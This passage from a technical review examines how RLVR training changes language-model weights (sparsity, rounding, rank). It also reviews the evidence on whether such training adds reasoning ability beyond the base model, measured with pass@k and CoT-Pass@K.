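In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the 0.00001 tolerance and found that 70.3% of weights were unchanged in DeepCoder-1.5B and 77.4% in DeepScaleR-1.5B. Zhu and colleagues give 45.5% and 53.8% for the same models. The choice of tolerance probably accounts for the whole gap, about a quarter of all the weights. The 86.0% for R1-Zero also rests on the looser tolerance. Tightening it lowered the other models' figures by 0.4 to 30 points, so an exact count for R1-Zero could be as low as the mid-50s.

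### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change is enough. They did a full training run, recorded which weights had changed, then repeated the run from the starting model with all the other weights frozen. They did this once with PRIME and once with DPO, a method that learns from preference data. With PRIME, the partly frozen model solved 72.2% of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8% for the fully trained one. With DPO, the partly frozen model averaged 41.9% over five tests, against 40.3% for the fully trained one.

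The partly frozen and fully trained models also ended with mostly the same weights, 90.5% of them for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights are the ones that the full run had left unchanged. If the PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the released model, then the two models matched on a little under 60% of the weights that the full run changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models match completely at a tolerance of 0.0001. But at their learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

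So the experiment shows that training can work without changing the other weights. It doesn't show that the chosen weights are special, because it didn't compare them with a random set of the same size.

### On-policy training and the shape of the pretrained weights

Zhu and colleagues explain the sparsity with three effects, which they call gates. The first is the pull of on-policy training toward the current model. They prove that if a step changes the model's outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the length of the weight update obeys

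$$\|\Delta\theta\| \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature along the update, a measure of how quickly the outputs change as the weights move. A small output change therefore allows only a small weight change, as long as every direction in the update matters to the outputs. With $K = 0.0001$ and $\mu = 1$, the limit is 0.014. With $\mu = 0.000001$, it is 14, which is hardly a limit. Large networks have many directions that barely affect the output, so the bound may be weak in practice. It also applies to one step at a time. In a DAPO run, Zhu and colleagues saw the divergence from the base model rise steadily.

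The second gate concerns where the updates go. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, with a strength called a singular value. In a pretrained model, a few of these patterns are much stronger than the rest, and changing them affects the model most. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, avoids changing the strong patterns. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest patterns barely rotated during reinforcement learning and rotated much more during SFT. Zhu and colleagues call the weights that contribute most to the strong patterns principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed small weights more often.

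They then tested whether the pretrained weights determine where the changes occur. They rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the function the network computed, then trained it again. The overlap with the weights that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others.

This is good evidence that the locations depend on the starting weights rather than on the task, but weaker evidence that training avoids sensitive directions. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need a larger update before their stored values change, so rounding alone would make principal weights look untouched. The rearrangement also changes which individual weights are small, so rounding alone would shift where the visible changes appear.

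Zhu and colleagues included a comparison with randomly chosen weights, which the earlier freezing experiment lacked. Using only the pretrained weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model, they picked the 74% that their theory predicts are easiest to change, and trained just those. The model averaged 56.2% on four mathematics tests, against 57.4% when all weights could change and 55.3% when a random 74% could. After a longer run, the three averages were 58.4%, 58.6% and 56.9%. Their selection beat the random one by only 0.9 points in the first run and 1.5 in the longer one.

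### How rounding hides small updates

Rounding is the third thing that can keep a weight from changing. Training software normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, adds each update to it, and converts it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.1 lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, so the gap between neighbouring values there is 0.0625 / 128, or about 0.00049. If the weight starts exactly on one of these values, the master copy has to move by half a gap, about 0.00024, before the bfloat16 weight changes.

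AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so most weights move by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.1 needs about 244 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. If the steps go up and down at random, the typical drift grows with the square root of their number, so the weight needs about 244², or 60,000, steps.

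| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Steps to change, same direction | Steps to change, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 31 | 930 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 244 | 60,000 |

Measurements from single steps fit this account closely. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same. From the sizes of the weights alone, they calculate that at least 95% to 98% would stay the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that nearly all the weights change in the 32-bit update, but only about 1% change in the 16-bit one.

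The evidence over a whole run is less complete but supports the same conclusion. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving performance.

A rough calculation shows how much of the sparsity rounding could explain. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.02, and each of $n$ updates moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$ in a random direction. Half a gap is about $|w|/360$ on average for a weight of size $|w|$, so the share of stored weights that change is roughly

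$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{360\,\eta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

With $\eta$ at 0.000001, about 81% of the weights are unchanged after 300 updates, 50% after 3,000 and 35% after 8,000. These figures are close to the range that Zhu and colleagues measured, which includes 38.4% unchanged in a 1.5-billion-weight model that its developers trained for over 3,000 steps. If each weight moved in the same direction at every update, 300 updates would change nearly all of them.

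The direction of the updates could therefore matter as much as their size, and this may be where reinforcement learning and SFT differ most. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each step's gradient with the running average of earlier ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. SFT also typically uses higher learning rates, and comparisons between published models don't control for this.

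Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't explain the sparsity, because the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights in which small updates can add up. That is right, but if the updates mostly cancel, precision and cancellation together could explain the sparsity without any preference for particular regions of the network.

For R1-Zero, the calculation predicts that only about a third of the weights stay unchanged after 8,000 updates, but the measured share is 86.0%. A lower learning rate, larger weights or the loose tolerance could each explain part of the difference. The model's mixture-of-experts architecture could also contribute, because it sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so some weights may get little training signal. The sparsest model in the table by Zhu and colleagues, at 91.7%, also has this architecture.

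It is also unclear whether sparsity lasts as training continues. Mukherjee and colleagues found that PRIME's sparsity fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 80%, which they take as a sign of convergence. But drift in random directions also slows with time, so sparsity could keep falling in a longer run. Wu and colleagues saw sparsity decline gradually in two PPO runs.

### Fewer changed weights with a simpler optimizer

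If rounding removes small updates, an optimizer that leaves small gradients small should change even fewer weights. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, which boosts small ones, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same number. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with both optimizers to compare them. The scores below are averages over six mathematics and science tests, and the sparsity figures again use the 0.00001 tolerance.

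| Model and training tasks | Optimizer | Unchanged weights | Effective rank | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | AdamW | 91.30% | 88.5% | 69.5% |
| | SGD | 99.99% | 26.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | AdamW | 91.09% | 87.8% | 58.2% |
| | SGD | 99.94% | 24.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic puzzles | AdamW | 86.69% | 87.0% | 57.1% |
| | SGD | 99.84% | 25.6% | 56.5% |

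SGD changed about one weight in 10,000 in the larger model, or some 800,000 of 8 billion. AdamW changed hundreds of times as many and scored about the same. SGD's exact count would probably be higher because of the tolerance. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so small differences in average score mean little. Even so, the number of changed weights reflects the optimizer more than how much the model learned.

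### Different runs change the same weights in different directions

Runs that start from the same model tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five models that different teams had trained from the same base on different data. They describe this as a stable bias built into the pretrained model.

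Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions, however. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion, each pair trained by reinforcement learning from the same base. In nearly every layer, the two updates were close to a right angle, so their directions had little in common. Rounding would explain why the positions still overlap, since small weights are the easiest to change in any run, whichever way they move.

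Wu and colleagues also merged the models, for instance by averaging their weights. Merging two SFT models improved accuracy on school-level mathematics problems, but merging two reinforcement learning models lowered it. The SFT models started from low scores, so they had more room to improve.

The drop in accuracy after averaging suggests that the useful changes differ between runs. If two updates contained the same useful change plus unrelated noise, averaging them would keep the useful part and cancel some of the noise. Near-right angles alone could mean only that each update is mostly noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to runs finding different shortcuts to the same answers.

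### Full rank and a nearly straight path

The rank of an update is the smallest number of column-times-row patterns that add up to it. A low-rank update needs only a few patterns, while a full-rank one needs as many as the matrix allows. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in four models averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of full rank. They concluded that reinforcement learning changes few weights but spreads the changes across nearly every direction.

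Other work describes the updates as almost one-dimensional. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that each weight matrix moves along a single direction during training, at a nearly constant rate. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most weights, and most tokens' log-probabilities, follow a straight line over training steps with an $R^2$ above 0.7. It also extends the weights' lines past the point where training stopped, and reaches the usual performance with a 6.1-fold speedup.

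Part of the conflict arises because the 99% figures describe the rank of one finished update, while the one-dimensional claim describes the path training takes to reach it. If training adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at each step, the path is a straight line, but the update has full rank after every step.

The rest of the conflict comes from how researchers measure rank. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* also calls the updates themselves low-rank. An exact count can miss this because it gives every pattern equal weight, however weak. For example, an update with one pattern of strength 10 and 999 patterns of strength 0.1 has an exact rank of 1,000, although the first pattern accounts for 91% of the total squared strength.

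The comparison of optimizers defines effective rank as the share of patterns needed to reach 99% of that total. For this update it is still 89%, almost the same as for AdamW. An update can therefore have a high effective rank even if it consists of one dominant pattern and a lot of weak noise, some of which rounding would add. A dominant pattern would also fit the success of methods that train very few parameters.

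The evidence for straight paths also needs caution, because a path of random steps in a very large number of dimensions looks fairly straight too. Its main direction accounts for about 61% of its variance, and its position along that direction changes smoothly from start to end. The successful extrapolation is stronger evidence that steady movement produces much of the gain.

Such a movement could occur even if the gradients at successive steps look unrelated. If 5% of each step follows a constant direction and the rest is random, the steady part is too small to see in any single step, but it matches the accumulated noise after about 400 steps and then outgrows it.

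### Large effects from small weight changes

A small change to the weights can still change behaviour a lot, because many tiny effects add up when they point the same way. Imagine a billion weights, each moved by 0.000001 in the direction that favours a particular token. For a typical weight of 0.02, this is a change of one part in 20,000. If moving a weight by 1 would shift the log-odds of that token by 0.001 on average, the total shift is

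$$10^9 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 1$$

and the odds of the token rise by a factor of 2.7. If the weights moved by the same amount in random directions, the typical shift would be only about 0.00003. Training finds the coordinated direction.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, observed a jump of this kind when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. On 64 puzzles, a single optimizer step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the accuracy of a 32-bit copy from 17% to 84%. The copy rounded to bfloat16 stayed at 19% through three steps. The single step probably removed some obstacle to an ability the model already had, such as a tendency to run out of space before answering, rather than teaching the model logic.

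In the longer runs, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step, and the rounded model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. The two copies of each weight differed by at most about 0.4%. Yet the gap in log-probability between the two models grew to 0.10 to 0.45 per token, and the 32-bit master copy could score 12 to 50 points below the rounded version. Training had sampled from the rounded model, so the effect of the small changes building up in the master copy was never tested.

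## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

The one-step jump on logic puzzles is only indirect evidence that the model could already solve them. A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, code and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Given enough attempts, the base models usually solved more problems than the same models after RLVR. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but teaches it no new reasoning. Other groups have reproduced the measurement but dispute the conclusion, mainly because a right answer can come from wrong reasoning.

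### What many attempts measure

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1. But the model has a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and is nearly certain to solve it within 1,024. Pass@1 therefore shows how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large $k$ comes close to counting the problems it can solve at all. The number of attempts has to stay realistic, because random typing would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues went up to between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test.

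The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. For example, on a test of 100 problems, a base model might solve 40 of them half the time, another 50 only 3% of the time, and the last 10 never. Training might then raise the success rate to 90% on the 40 and to 20% on 30 of the 50, but lower it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
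| 1 | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| 8 | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| 32 | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% | 70.0% |

The trained model is about twice as accurate on one attempt, but the base overtakes it at around 30 attempts. A real model's probability of solving a problem would rarely reach exactly zero. If the trained model still solved one of the 20 lost problems once in 10,000 attempts, it would fail all 256 attempts 97% of the time. So a fall in pass@256 shows that some solutions became rare, but the model may still be able to produce them.

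In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers to a problem once, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random $k$ of the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When $k$ equals $n$, this is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used models that the SimpleRL team had trained with GRPO from the pretrained LLaMA-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They compared each model with its base on six sets of problems, from school-level word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME. Both models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

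They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors tokens that are already likely, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. These settings probably understate what the base model can do, since the 95% cutoff also removes unlikely tokens that would have helped. A higher temperature might not have helped, though, because the base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0.

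On all six tests, the trained models led when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested two models known for strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. On the 2024 exam, the trained model started nearly 30% ahead, but the base overtook it. The exam has only 30 problems, so a lead of a few points at large $k$ would be one or two problems.

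The code results followed the same pattern. CodeR1-Zero, which started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, fell behind its base at large $k$ on three programming benchmarks. So did DeepCoder-14B, whose starting model had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek R1. For visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on two other problem sets, leaving out the multiple-choice questions. It also fell behind its base at large $k$.

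### Which problems each model solved

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base solved 23 of the 30 problems. After SimpleRL training, the model solved 19, all among those 23. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the base solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model solved one problem that the base did not, and failed four that the base had solved.

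Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the higher average comes from solving the same problems more reliably. Their histogram of accuracy per problem on Minerva supports this interpretation. After training, more problems had an accuracy near 100%, fewer were at 10% or 20%, and more were at zero.

They then tested whether the trained model's solutions, and not only its answers, were already within the base's range. They measured this with perplexity,

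$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

which is low when a model finds a text of $T$ tokens predictable. They drew 16 solutions each from the base and the trained model for two AIME problems. The base found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the most predictable of its own.

The perplexity test is weak evidence that the base could have written those solutions, because it covers two problems and perplexity averages over every token. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one token that the base had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test mostly confirms that the average per-token shift is small, which the comparisons of output distributions had already shown.

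Training on another model's text had the opposite effect on coverage. DeepSeek distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions, text that the base would hardly ever have written itself. The distilled model beat its base by a wide margin at every $k$, while Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same base with RLVR, did not.

### Six algorithms and longer training

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them. They trained on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, then tested on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems.

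| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The six algorithms give similar results. Pass@1 more than doubles, while pass@256 stays within about two points of the base model's. Three of the six match or slightly exceed the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six do on MATH500. These results support the claim that training made few new problems solvable, but they show hardly any drop in pass@256.

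The loss of coverage appeared as training went on, so its size depends on when training stops. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. On MATH500, pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, just below the base model's score.

Yue and colleagues tried three ways to explain or prevent the loss. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large $k$. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

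The KL result matters for any plan to limit drift from the base. Because the penalty takes the trained model as the first argument of the KL divergence, it increases very little when the trained model drops a rare solution. If the base solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model drops that solution and rescales everything else, the divergence is $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02 nats, while pass@256 on that problem falls from 99% to zero. This explains why a small penalty might fail to protect coverage, but not why it would make coverage worse, an effect that repeated runs would need to confirm.

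### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the correct answer within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A language model can guess better because it can often narrow the range. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore argues that on problems with numeric answers, pass@k at large $k$ reflects the number of attempts more than the reasoning.

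If this is right, the crossing may not mean much. If the base model in the worked example had solved the 20 lost problems only by lucky guesses, the trained model would have lost nothing of value. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. In the example, the base model covers 40% of the problems with τ at 10% and 90% with τ at 1%, while the trained model covers 70% at both. A higher threshold removes guesses, but it also removes sound solutions that the model rarely finds, which a test of latent ability is meant to detect.

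Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer correctly without any working, which left 18. Of the rarely solved problems among these, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. On the visual problems, each model had a sound solution to 7 of 8.

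These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the GSM8K results. The AIME sample is much smaller, and the verdict depends on whether the reader accepts a valid method with arithmetic errors. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The model uses a valid formula and reaches the right answer, 73, but only because two errors cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905.

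Guessing is a much weaker explanation for code, because a program has to pass every unit test. The crossing in the programming results and the near-complete overlap between the problems the two models solved are therefore harder to dismiss than the AIME curves.

### Requiring sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection with a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the final result is right and a second language model approves the chain of thought. The second model was an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from a version of R1. It checked each solution three times, and the paper reports results for requiring at least one, a majority or all of the checks to be positive.

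They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base caught up with the trained model and even passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base can't have memorized its solutions. In one of their examples, about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model assumes without justification that the rhombus is a square and still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

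The advantage didn't extend to every test. Training made little difference on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base could already solve those problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model did not improve on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because DAPO's training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and answers in other forms.

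The judge is the weak point because Wen and colleagues confirmed its verdicts by hand only on some difficult problems, and the same model can make the same mistake in all three checks. They also told it to flag missing steps, which might favour a trained model that writes out its working more fully.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the metric by planting errors in either the reasoning or the final answer of solutions. With two newer models as judges, approval fell sharply when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that the verdict depends partly on the answer. But CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only on solutions with correct answers. A judge that relies on the answer would approve too many lucky guesses, which would help the base model more than the trained one. This fault probably doesn't explain DAPO's lead, but it does limit what the metric can detect. Between two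 generations of models, the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 as most answers became correct.

The two sets of checks conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues asked whether the base model has a sound solution to problems it rarely solves, mostly for 7-billion-weight models after a fairly light training run. Wen and colleagues asked how many problems each model solves soundly, for a 32-billion-weight model after a stronger run. A base model can have sound solutions to most of the problems it solves and still solve fewer soundly than DAPO does. The claim that the base could already do everything the trained model does has not held up on the hardest and newest mathematics, but it remains plausible for the easier tests and for code.

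### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR favours sound reasoning although the reward depends only on the answer. Let $p_c$ be the share of sampled solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound one ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

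$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning},\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c$ at 20%, $\alpha$ at 90% and $\beta$ at 10%, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore pushes sound solutions up and unsound ones down.

The proof needs $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a model has learned a shortcut that happens to work. A small model may also be so bad at the full calculation that skipping it doesn't lower its accuracy. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that on problems about probability and cause, solutions contained fewer derivation errors after RLVR, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. But models with 3 billion weights learned to avoid the main calculation and often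 gave an answer with no working.

Even when the condition holds, training rewards lucky guesses. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of the solutions that reached correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, CoT-Pass@K improved within the first 20 training steps of 16 gradient updates each. Such an early gain fits elicitation better than the slow acquisition of new methods.

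### Why rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the loss of coverage to small samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, and the problem then provides no training signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights, and the rare solution can vanish before training reinforces it. The loss doesn't follow from the training objective, since the best possible model under a KL penalty raises the odds of even the rarest correct answers.

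Zhou tested a change to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. If none of eight answers from the frozen base model is correct, the method skips the usual update for that problem and applies a KL penalty toward the base instead. In three runs with different random seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO on Omni-MATH. Ordinary GRPO lost problems that the base rarely solved, and the modified version kept more of them. A KL penalty may therefore protect coverage better when it applies only to the problems most at risk.

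Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, study problems that the model already solves some of the time. If one answer in eight to such a problem is correct, the estimated chance of failing all 256 attempts is $(7/8)^{256}$, about one in a thousand trillion. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of solutions. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

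They also followed the problems that the base model failed on all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This required replacing GRPO's reward with a fixed −1 for each wrong answer, not compared with the rest of the group, so that training still made those answers less likely when all eight were wrong.

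Some of the movement in both directions is noise. If a model's chance of solving a problem hasn't changed, and it gets one correct answer across two batches of 256, that answer falls in the later batch half the time. Five correct answers would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. The one programming problem that only the trained model solved could easily be noise.

The falls in overall pass@256 imply that the losses still outweighed the gains. But a model can gain some new abilities despite a net decline, so the crossing doesn't prove that training added none.

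### Replications and model size

Chen, Zheng and colleagues reproduced the crossing with GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. On MATH500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on Olympiad problems and by 8.5 on Minerva. They counted a response as correct if any formatted answer in it matched the right one, which raised the base model's scores on every test. RLVR therefore partly teaches a model how to present an answer, which probably accounts for some of the jump from 34.5% to about 75% on MATH500 in the comparison of six algorithms.

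*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 in some pairings of model and test and lowered it in others, ending slightly below the base on average. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 across 13 checkpoints on GSM8K and found that the base did not overtake the trained model as the number of attempts grew. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The base already solved nearly all the problems, which agrees with Yue and colleagues that the ability came from the base, but the rise in coverage contradicts their finding that training reduces it.

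Tasks that require gathering outside information over several steps may behave differently. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. They tested it on 100 questions that needed two separate searches and 100 where the second search depended on the result of the first. On each set, the trained model solved five problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. On the dependent searches, the two models did about equally well with a single attempt, and the trained model did better as the number of attempts grew, whereas the base model usually overtakes the trained one.

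If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as ten to two would occur about 2% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, the model gained three and lost three, which gives a sense of the noise. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and a few questions.

Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights. Zhou, Zhai and colleagues, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues all used models with 7 billion, and Bangera and Gupta used 1 billion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues say the pattern has yet to be verified in larger models. DeepSeek has released the weights of both R1-Zero and its base model, so outside researchers could run the same comparison at 671 billion weights, though sampling hundreds of long answers per problem would be expensive.

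## Cases where training added new abilities

In some experiments, the trained model solves problems that the base model fails on every attempt. Training may have made the model more reliable at steps it already knew, so that it can now complete a long chain of them. It may instead have taught the model to combine steps it had only taken separately, or to take a step it could not take at all. The pass@k curves can look the same in all these cases, so what we can conclude from each experiment depends largely on how well it distinguishes them.

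### Training a small model for longer

Researchers at NVIDIA made the best-known claim that training added new abilities. They argued that studies finding none had stopped training too early and had used models already specialized in mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had already trained to write long reasoning by imitating R1. The training set had about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 on following instructions. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

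Long GRPO runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too alike to learn from. To counter this, Liu and colleagues sampled at a high temperature of 1.2, let a token's probability rise by 40% before clipping stopped the gradient, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001, but it could dominate the objective and slow learning as the model drifted from the frozen reference. Sometimes the KL jumped while scores levelled off, and extending the first run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. So they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. They did this several times over eight successive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours.

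The resets matter for any plan to cap the distance from the base because they remove past drift from the penalty. Scores kept improving after resets, so some of the gains may have needed more distance than the original penalty allowed, though restarting the optimizer could also explain the improvement. The team plotted KL throughout, but the resets kept moving the reference, so the plot does not show the distance from the starting model.

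On a single attempt, the trained model beat its starting model by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 on the puzzles. In a separate paper on ProRL, the NVIDIA team reported tasks on which the starting model failed at every sampling budget, up to 256 attempts, while the trained model passed 100% of the time. The team concluded that reinforcement learning can discover solution paths that the base model entirely lacks.

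Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues found that it kept putting its answers in a box, as in mathematics competitions, instead of between the tags required for the puzzles. A model that does this fails however many attempts it gets, but it can reach near-perfect scores just by learning to use the tags.

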